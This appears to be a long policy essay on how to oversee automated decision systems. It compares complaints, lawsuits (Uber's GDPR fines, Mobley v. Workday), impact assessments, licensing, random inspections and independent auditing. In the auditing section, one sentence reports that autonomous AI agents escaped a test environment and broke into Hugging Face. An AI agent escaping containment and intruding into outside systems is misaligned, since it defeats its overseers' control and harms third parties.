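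Two organisations helped the drivers with their complaint. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from digital platforms, worked with a group of French drivers led by Brahim Ben Ali, according to its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, took up the case for 171 drivers. In a statement on the first fine, LDH (2024) said Uber had made it very difficult for drivers to obtain and interpret data about their log-ins, their routes and customers' comments on their work.

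The French data protection authority received the collective complaint in 2020, and the organisation added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the French authority passed the file to the Dutch one. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The French authority helped to analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision.

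The complaint led to three fines:

| Decision | Fine | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers properly about their data |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transferring drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Deactivating drivers by software alone, and telling them too little about it |

The July 2024 fine shows that complaints can expose harms that victims cannot notice themselves, which partly rebuts a common criticism of relying on complaints. A driver cannot tell that a company has copied his data to a server in California. The regulator learned of the breach because an organised group examined how Uber handled data and included its findings in the same complaint.

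In the 2026 decision, the Dutch authority found that Uber's deactivations involved no human and so broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

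Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, compares the sum with the legal ceiling. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, and the maximum is 4% of that:

€44.5 billion × 4% = €1.78 billion

The authority imposed a little under half the maximum fine. It did not say how much was for the automated decisions and how much for the poor information.

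Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through software alone, which would suggest that it once did. Neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August, so outsiders could not check who was right. But the finding does not depend entirely on this dispute, because a temporary suspension can also be an unlawful automated decision, and Uber reportedly responded only that its suspensions were short.

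Uber also argued that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total either, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm. A high fine per driver could still make sense as a deterrent if most companies that do the same thing never face a complaint.

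By October 2026 Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final judgment. Uber is also contesting the €290 million fine. Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or reversed after years of appeals, so Uber may not end up paying the full €825 million.

Uber had changed its practice long before the fine. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026), a spokesperson says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

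#### Eight years from the first suspensions

One objection is that this took far too long. A driver cut off by the software in 2018 waited two years for the complaint to reach the French authority and another six for the decision. None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, which will take more time.

Defenders of acting on complaints can point out that Uber stopped the conduct in 2022, well before the case ended. That was about two years after the complaint and one year after the Dutch investigation opened. The timing is consistent with the investigation having persuaded Uber to change, but Uber may have had other reasons. If the investigation did persuade Uber, the complaint protected drivers about four years before the fine.

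Some of the delay also came from how Europe handles complaints. The file had to move between countries, and the Dutch authority decided the three issues one after another, leaving automated deactivation until last, though it could have chosen a different order. The GDPR also lets an authority temporarily ban a use of data, which could protect people while an investigation continues. Using this power early would remove much of the objection, but it would sometimes stop a system that turns out to be lawful.

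The case also counts against relying on rules alone. Legislators had written Article 22 in advance, and it applied from May 2018. By the Dutch authority's account, Uber's software still deactivated drivers unlawfully for four years, and nobody enforced the rule until the drivers complained. Supporters of early standards can fairly answer that the drivers could not have complained under Article 22 if legislators had not written it, and that an inspection in 2018 might have spared them.

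The drivers had advantages that many people lack. They knew which company had cut them off, they noticed at once because their income stopped, and they could find others in the same position. A rejected job applicant often has none of these advantages, as later evidence on how rarely people complain will show.

### Mobley v. Workday and the private lawsuit

A victim can also go to court without waiting for a regulator. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday in 2023. He says that companies using its software passed him over for more than 100 positions (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Four other people over forty joined him. In 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised their allegations that they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

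#### Can a vendor be liable?

American discrimination law was written for employers, so Mobley's lawyers had to argue that it also covered Workday, which sells software to employers. They argued that Workday was an "employment agency", a category the law covers separately, and that it was an "agent" of the employers who used its tools. The judge rejected the first argument because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. She accepted the second as plausible because Workday's customers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

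The reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA ruling. If the company with the formula in effect does the sorting, the law can apply to that company. Otherwise, applicants would have to sue each employer separately, usually over a handful of rejections that prove little. A claim against the vendor can combine rejections from thousands of employers. The employers may remain liable too.

In June 2026 the judge extended the claims further. She rejected Workday's argument and held that California's discrimination law could protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted unlawfully from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. But she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the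 right procedure to add it. She also struck out a new theory that Workday was a direct employer, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

These rulings determine what the plaintiffs may try to prove. Workday says the claims are false. It says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

#### What the court can open

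Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has continued while the federal regulator has withdrawn. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday asked the court to dismiss his amended complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission relied on its own guidance about hiring software, which it later deleted. The commission has since stopped pursuing cases based only on unequal results, so it is unlikely to demand evidence of such results, but private plaintiffs can use the court's powers whichever party holds the White House.

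In October 2025 Workday gave the plaintiffs a list of its customers, which they can use to demand records from those employers. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce documents it had prepared under federal reporting and contracting rules, including reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these documents may show whether the company knew of gaps between groups.

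The same order denied the plaintiffs the most useful evidence, Workday's own tests for bias. The judge held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh says the protection covers the data, the testing code and the results. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found.

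This is a problem for Shavell's argument, because liability is supposed to encourage companies to look for harm and fix it. If test results can become evidence against them, companies have a reason to run the tests through their lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues advise them to do so. A company can still privately fix what it finds, but outsiders can't tell whether it has. The judge upheld the privilege partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. A law requiring vendors to file their tests might therefore make lawsuits like this one easier to win.

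The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicants' records from Workday. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it controls, and CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under Workday's standard contract, its customers, the employers, own their data. Some of those employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate. The plaintiffs have to subpoena the employers one at a time, whereas a regulator with power over both the vendor and the employers could order each to hand over its part of the records.

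#### Where the case stands

More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group, but the parties did not agree on how to notify them until December.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. Their request to represent a wider class was due in January 2026, but a week before the deadline they asked for six more months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) describes evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers in the three months since receiving the list, and had apparently left volumes of documents unread. The judge, who thought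 the case might affect hundreds of millions of people, cancelled the deadline and questioned whether the lawyers could represent them adequately.

Better lawyers might have moved the case faster, so the delay is not entirely due to the use of lawsuits. But a system that relies on private claims depends on whoever brings them, and a case this large needs more money and staff than many law firms have. Rules made in advance can also be slow. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. They will then apply even to companies that nobody has sued.

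If the judge grants Workday's request to break up the group behind the age claim, each member would have to find a lawyer and sue separately. For most, the likely compensation would not justify the cost.

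## The case for setting standards and inspecting before harm

Few people will sue over one lost chance at a job, even when the same fault has denied thousands of others theirs. Supporters of earlier oversight expect this to be normal with software. They want officials to set standards for automated decisions and check systems against them, without waiting for a victim to notice the harm and contest it.

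### Why waiting is expensive

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt used software to check whether people had been overpaid welfare. It took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits. The software counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had earned nothing, and calculated a debt that the person did not owe. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people on this basis before it conceded that the method was unlawful.

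A clerk who misunderstood a rule might have made the same mistake in a few hundred cases while other clerks got it right, but software repeats the mistake every time it applies the rule. One correction to the software fixes every later case, which is easier than retraining an office full of clerks, but somebody in charge first has to accept that there is a fault. Many people disputed their Robodebts, and the national ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the scheme ran for two more years. The government eventually refunded the money, but it could not undo the years people had spent dealing with debt collectors, and a royal commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves.

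Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law, so an outsider entitled to read that advice could have caught the problem before it started. But the officials in charge had the same advice and went ahead, so inspecting in advance does little good unless the examiner can stop the scheme.

Each Robodebt victim received a letter with a wrong number on it, but most screening software leaves no such evidence. Tutt (2017) argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that lawsuits and criminal law would fail against complex software, partly for lack of such evidence. If a hiring tool rejects an unusual number of women, the cause could be a programmer's typo, a badly designed training method, data that reflect discrimination elsewhere in society, or chance, and a court may never find out which. Tutt added that lawyers have not settled what negligence means for software,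 and that blame is hard to divide when one company writes the code, another sells the training data and a third has a human confirm the results.

Courts have since handled divided blame better than Tutt expected, as the SCHUFA and Workday rulings show. They have made less progress in tracing the cause of harm, and Mobley's case against Workday has not yet produced a finding on discrimination.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) doubted that the usual answer, giving people more rights, would help much. They thought companies could explain their models better than most people supposed, but worried that a good explanation might make a person feel protected without giving them a practical way to change the result. They called this "an illusion of remedy". Privacy law has long left individuals to protect themselves, though they lack the time to do it. Edwards and Veale would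 keep individual rights, but put more effort into impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf to influence how companies design systems.

These arguments show that complaints miss a great deal of harm, but whether officials would find that harm depends on the tool they use.

### Impact assessments

The best-known impact assessment comes from Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued in 2019. It covers most federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people.

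1. The department fills in a questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions. Most concern risk, such as whether the people affected are vulnerable and how hard it would be to reverse a decision. The rest concern precautions, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias.
2. The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, it may reduce that score by 15%.
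3. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels. Scores up to 25% mean Level I, for effects that are brief and easy to reverse. Scores above 75% mean Level IV, for effects that are permanent.
4. The level determines the department's duties. From Level II upwards, outside experts must review the system. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval.
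5. The department publishes the results.

Say a benefits system scores 55%. That puts it on Level III, so an official has to make each final decision. If the department then reports enough precautions, the score falls:

55% × 0.85 = 46.75%

The system is now at Level II, where the software may decide alone. The department scores its own answers, so it can remove the human from the process by rating its own precautions generously. Publishing the answers is supposed to discourage this, because journalists and academics can compare them with what they know about the system.

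The AI Act contains a milder version. From December 2027, public bodies that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The same requirement applies to private companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, but not to private employers in general.

An impact assessment is inexpensive and comes early enough to change the design, but the people who write it usually want the system to go ahead. The officials behind Robodebt could have completed the Canadian questionnaire, but it is very unlikely that their answers would have stopped a scheme the government was counting on for savings.

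### Conformity assessment

A system can fail a conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that the system meets legal requirements. Under the AI Act, these include suitable training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

One of the Act's two procedures is self-assessment. The provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the system in an EU database.

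A "notified body", an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has authorised, carries out external assessments. It reviews the provider's quality management and documentation, can demand further tests, and as a last resort can examine the trained model and its parameters. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III.

| Use | Who assesses the system |
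|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits | The provider |
| Face recognition and other biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applied the EU's official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

Decisions about jobs, loans and benefits therefore all fall under self-assessment. Legislators kept external assessment narrow at first because outside certifiers had little experience with this kind of software. That was reasonable, since a certificate from someone who doesn't understand the model could be worse than none, but it means no third party has to look at a hiring tool before an employer starts using it. The paperwork becomes useful to outsiders later, when an authority asks for it and can fine a provider whose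 declaration was wrong.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a company has to wait for an official's approval. Tutt modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.

His agency would first sort software by how predictable and explainable it is, and leave the great majority alone. A company with an opaque product for a risky use would have to apply for approval. The agency would help it design studies to show that the product met a performance standard, then approve the product, refuse it, or approve it only for certain uses. A company that sold unapproved software, or used approved software for a use the agency had not approved, would face penalties.

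Tutt's sample standard for hiring software is that, with 95% confidence, the favoured applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. This adds a statistical test to the US four-fifths rule. Passing it may not make a tool fair, but the standard would force vendors to collect evidence. If a tool recommended Black and White applicants at the overall rates in the pymetrics data, which give an impact ratio of 0.90, the vendor would need results from several hundred people in each group to be 95% confident that the true ratio was above 0.8. Many start-ups sell products they have never tested on that many people.

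Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence for hiring or credit software, and history suggests that one will come only after a disaster. Tutt (2016) noted in the blog post *An FDA for Algorithms* that Congress expanded the reach of the FDA, the standard example of oversight before harm, after several serious tragedies. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, a new law made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it.

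### Inspections and the California experiment

Assessments and licences concern what a company says about its system before launch, while an inspector who arrives unannounced can see how the company uses it. Under random inspection, the regulator draws organisations by lot from a list of those it covers, visits them, checks what it finds against the rules and orders them to fix any violations. This is a form of the "police patrol" that McCubbins and Schwartz thought wasteful, but it gives every organisation on the list some chance of a visit, even if nobody has complained about it.

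No one has tested advance inspection on automated decisions. The best evidence comes from workplace safety in California, where the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of these inspections in *Science* in 2012. Levine explained the study to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

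Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where an accident has just happened. Injuries usually fall after a bad spell anyway, so an ordinary inspection can look effective when it did nothing. The study matched each of 409 randomly inspected firms with a similar firm in the same industry and region. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

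Annual injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There were signs that the improvement lasted at least five years. A firm in the study had average compensation costs of $25,253 a year, so the direct saving was:

$25,253 × 26% ≈ $6,566 a year

Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and insurers a total of $98,000 to $197,000, but most of that estimate depends on business executives' guesses about indirect costs such as lost production.

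The researchers also checked whether inspections hurt the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed. Employment was 2.7% higher after inspection, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was much less precise, with an interval from −8.4% to 8.8%, so sales could have fallen or risen substantially.

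Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor's review of it, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the full list from which the regulator had drawn firms for inspection, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom over which of the selected firms to visit. The review still attributed at least part of the improvement to the inspections.

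A later study by the same team had a proper lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a federal programme covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not chosen in a given year were inspected within the next three. Both would dilute the effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger reduction of 9% in serious injuries per inspection over five years. It seems safe to say that inspections reduce serious injuries by a single-digit percentage.

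#### Random or targeted?

Random assignment helps researchers measure the effect of inspections, but it may be a poor way to choose which plants to inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. Of these, 481 received extra inspections, which the regulator had to assign at random (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers' model suggests that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

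The American data point the same way. Johnson and his co-authors estimate that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. That matters when, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, report, the federal agency and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces. (A regulator that picked its targets this way would be making automated decisions of its own.)

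A targeted inspection needs some signal of where the trouble is, and for automated decisions the most obvious signal is a complaint. The Gujarat result therefore gives some support to acting on complaints, but it gives stronger support to using well-informed inspectors, because the plants' regulator used its own knowledge of pollution.

#### From factories to software

Inspecting software could be more productive than inspecting workplaces. An inspector who makes a vendor fix a ranking model may protect applicants at every employer that uses it, while one who makes a factory guard its saws protects only the people in that factory. The results of past decisions also stay in a database, whereas a dangerous ladder can disappear before the inspector comes back.

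Other differences suggest that inspection may work less well for automated decisions than for workplace safety. A safety inspector can see a missing guard and look up the rule that requires it, but finding a gap in outcomes between groups requires collecting and comparing the results, and in many places the law doesn't specify how large a gap is unlawful. A company can also change its model the day after an inspection. Workplace inspections may work partly because they draw managers' attention to dangers they already want to avoid, since injuries cost them money. Employers have less reason to worry about wrongly rejecting applicants, because they usually see no financial loss from it.

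The California study also needed an independent count of injuries. No country keeps a similar count of people whom software wrongly turned down, so nobody could yet run the equivalent experiment. I would infer from the study that inspections probably improve conduct where the rules are clear, but I would not apply the 9% figure to automated decisions.

### Audit offices and the first sweeps

Public audit offices have gone further than most regulators in examining systems that nobody has reported. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using, including the police's system for predicting where crime would happen. It tested them against requirements it had published the year before, which covered governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their system for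 bias, and no citizen could have known to complain about that.

The Court of Audit can report a problem to parliament, but it can't fine anybody or switch anything off. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority set up a department to coordinate algorithm supervision in 2023, but a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud probably did more to prompt both steps than the audit did. When the Court of Audit returned to the subject in 2024, public bodies reported 433 AI systems to it. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only about 5% were in the register.

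Denmark has begun inspections that can lead to penalties. In September 2026, its digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had finished its first inspections for AI practices banned by the AI Act. The inspections covered telemarketing, among other industries, and ended about nineteen months after the bans took effect in February 2025. Under Danish law (Retsinformation), the agency enforces the bans on manipulation, social scoring and inferring workers' emotions, while the data protection authority enforces the ban on predicting that a particular person will commit a crime.

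A ban is the easiest rule to inspect for, because the inspector only has to check whether a company does what is banned. Denmark was slower with other parts of the Act. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that when the rules on telling people they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026, the country had still not appointed a national supervisor for them, and people had nowhere in Denmark to complain.

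Australia is at an earlier stage. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government regulate automated decisions by public agencies and consider a body to monitor and audit them. On 20 July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would draw up a federal framework, according to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The government had not decided most of what would determine whether the framework would stop another Robodebt: which systems it would cover, whether contractors would have to comply, how people could appeal and who would supervise it.

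### Frozen rules, ignorant regulators and false reassurance

Critics argue that software changes too quickly for advance rules. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* calls the growing number of proposals for licences, audits and impact statements an "onslaught". Legislators can reduce the problem of rapid change by specifying results and leaving the design to the company, as Tutt's hiring standard does. They can also provide for revision. The European Commission has to review the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses regularly, and can add some high-risk uses without a new law. In May it issued a report on whether to amend the lists, *Rapport vedtaget i henhold til artikel 112, stk. 1* (2026).

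Requiring a new assessment for every substantial change can also lead a company to leave a known flaw unfixed to avoid the paperwork. The FDA now lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes with their application, and then make those changes without seeking approval again. This seems a good solution for routine retraining. But Marks argues in *Automating FDA Regulation* that, in its faster approval routes, the agency accepts weaker evidence at the start in return for a promise of closer monitoring later, which moves some of the risk back to the first users.

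Shavell's point that companies know more than regulators is harder to answer. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) replies that regulators know less partly because they don't have to approve anything. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out as a condition of selling them. Fines give companies a weaker reason to investigate, because rich companies can budget for them. The largest of Uber's fines was less than 2% of its 2025 turnover.

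The reply is convincing for drugs, where regulators and companies agree that a clinical trial is the right test. For hiring software, they would first have to agree on what counts as a good result. The regulator would also need staff skilled enough to recognise a bad study and the independence to reject it. Tutt acknowledges the complaint that federal agencies have tunnel vision, react to whatever is in the news and treat similar risks inconsistently, but he thinks expertise and political insulation would help. Federal agencies quickly dropped disparate-impact cases in 2025, which suggests that political insulation may be harder to provide than expertise.

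Finally, official approval may protect a bad system. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of companies capturing the agency meant to regulate them. Tschider (2021) describes how American courts have nearly closed off liability claims over medical devices because the FDA had already reviewed the devices so thoroughly. If the same happened with hiring software, a vendor could use its licence as a defence against Mobley's claims.

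But this protection comes from the medical device statute, which overrides conflicting state requirements. Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug that the FDA had approved. Legislators can therefore require approval and still allow lawsuits, if they say so clearly. The AI Act also lets an authority order a provider to fix or withdraw a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

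## The case for independent auditors outside government

Officials need people who understand a system before they can approve, inspect or ban it, and few governments employ enough of them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Congress, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new staff to oversee automated decisions across the American economy. Companies have far more experts, but those experts work for the people selling the software. Supporters of independent auditing therefore want to create a private profession of auditors. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects these auditors to "act like financial accounting firms".

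An accountant who audits a listed company needs a qualification, follows published standards and sees confidential records. Investors read a short signed opinion instead of the ledgers. A software auditor could do something similar for job applicants, who can't examine a vendor's formula themselves. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues imagined one trusted body doing this. An auditing profession would instead have many competing firms, which could pay market salaries and specialise in hiring, credit or insurance.

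Letting companies check themselves has a poor record in other industries. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify much of its own work.

Even a skilled public body can fail to test for an important problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without comparing its errors across racial groups. It did so only after *Gender Shades*, an academic study that no company had commissioned, found large accuracy gaps in software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. The institute then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

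Another argument is political. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments will control regulation and enforcement anyway, so leaving most audits to private organisations stops one institution from controlling everything. The American retreat from disparate-impact cases makes this more persuasive, because a president can't direct private auditors as easily as federal agencies. But a private auditor can't order a company to change anything. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and want governments to set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones.

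### How the profession would work

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 American audit schemes in fields as different as organic food and nursing homes. They concluded that the label "third-party audit" guarantees little. If a company chooses the auditor, pays the bill, decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the result, the audit may work no better than the company checking itself.

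Their design for AI has five main parts:

- A national incident system would collect reports of harm, as the FDA does for medicines. Regulators would use the reports to decide which systems most need an audit.
- An oversight board would set standards, discipline bad auditors, and decide whether auditors must rotate between clients or stop selling them other services.
- A professional body would train and accredit auditors.
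- Vetted auditors would get protected access to a company's data and systems, and some protection from lawsuits. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose accreditation.
- A register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so a company couldn't bury a bad one.

Because of the incident system, this design also depends partly on complaints and shares their main weakness, that some harm goes unreported.

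Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation of AI auditors by a professional body to a state licence. Licences tend to reduce the number of people who can do a job, and demand for auditors may grow quickly. Most of the studies they cite on accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did not improve the work. The evidence for training is better. Food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

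They would also open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups, since academics may prefer new questions over those that matter to the people affected. This could give outsiders access that companies now reserve for auditors they have chosen. But the risk of losing accreditation might make some journalists more cautious.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean that someone spent a week reading documents or a year testing the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much checking supports a conclusion. The levels are meant for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, not for the employers and banks that use them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security, and social harms such as emotional dependence, so discrimination in hiring is at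 most a side issue. But vendors build hiring tools on these models, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could catch | What they would still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Obvious failures, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
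| 2, moderate | Months | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | That the parts they did not sample are similar, and that nobody is deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

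An auditor at Level 1 mostly tests the system from outside and reads what the company provides. At Level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff, to see whether people follow the written policies. At Level 3 the auditor can inspect everything. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for these developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged Level 3 very difficult and Level 4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Many of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or would benefit from demand for them, which is a reason to read their case for more auditing with some care.

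The scale could be useful well beyond these companies. Applicants learn very little when a vendor says its hiring tool "passed an independent audit", but they would learn from a stated level what the auditor had taken on trust. On this scale, New York City's bias audits would be at or below Level 1, because an auditor can satisfy the law by calculating impact ratios from data that the employer or vendor supplies.

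### Invited and uninvited auditors

Many of the best-known findings about automated decisions come from people who examined a company's system without being invited. Their position differs from a hired auditor's in almost every respect.

| | Auditor the company hires or invites | Auditor who comes uninvited |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including the model and internal documents | Public pages, results from test accounts, and data that volunteers donate |
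| Can publish | Often only what the company has agreed to release | Whatever they can defend in court |
| Can be sued for | Breaking confidentiality, careless work, or a finding that damages the company | Breaking terms of use, hacking, invading privacy or defamation |

Companies have often controlled the audits they pay for. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of just one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue's public relations staff handled the announcement, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. In the audit that pymetrics funded, the company helped frame the questions. Bommasani and colleagues later negotiated better terms with pymetrics, so a company that cooperates with an audit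 doesn't always control it.

Investigators may have little freedom even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, whereas even a Level 1 audit normally lasts a few weeks. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

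Uninvited auditors choose their own questions, but companies can obstruct or intimidate them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it targets advertisements. Instagram threatened legal action against AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had criticised it. Companies can also block researchers by closing their accounts or putting the service behind a paywall.

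American courts have removed one of the worst threats to outside auditors, which was criminal prosecution for breaking a website's terms. Christian Sandvig and other researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles. The sites' terms banned fake accounts, so the researchers feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking such terms was not a crime under that law. A website could still ban the researchers or sue them for breach of contract.

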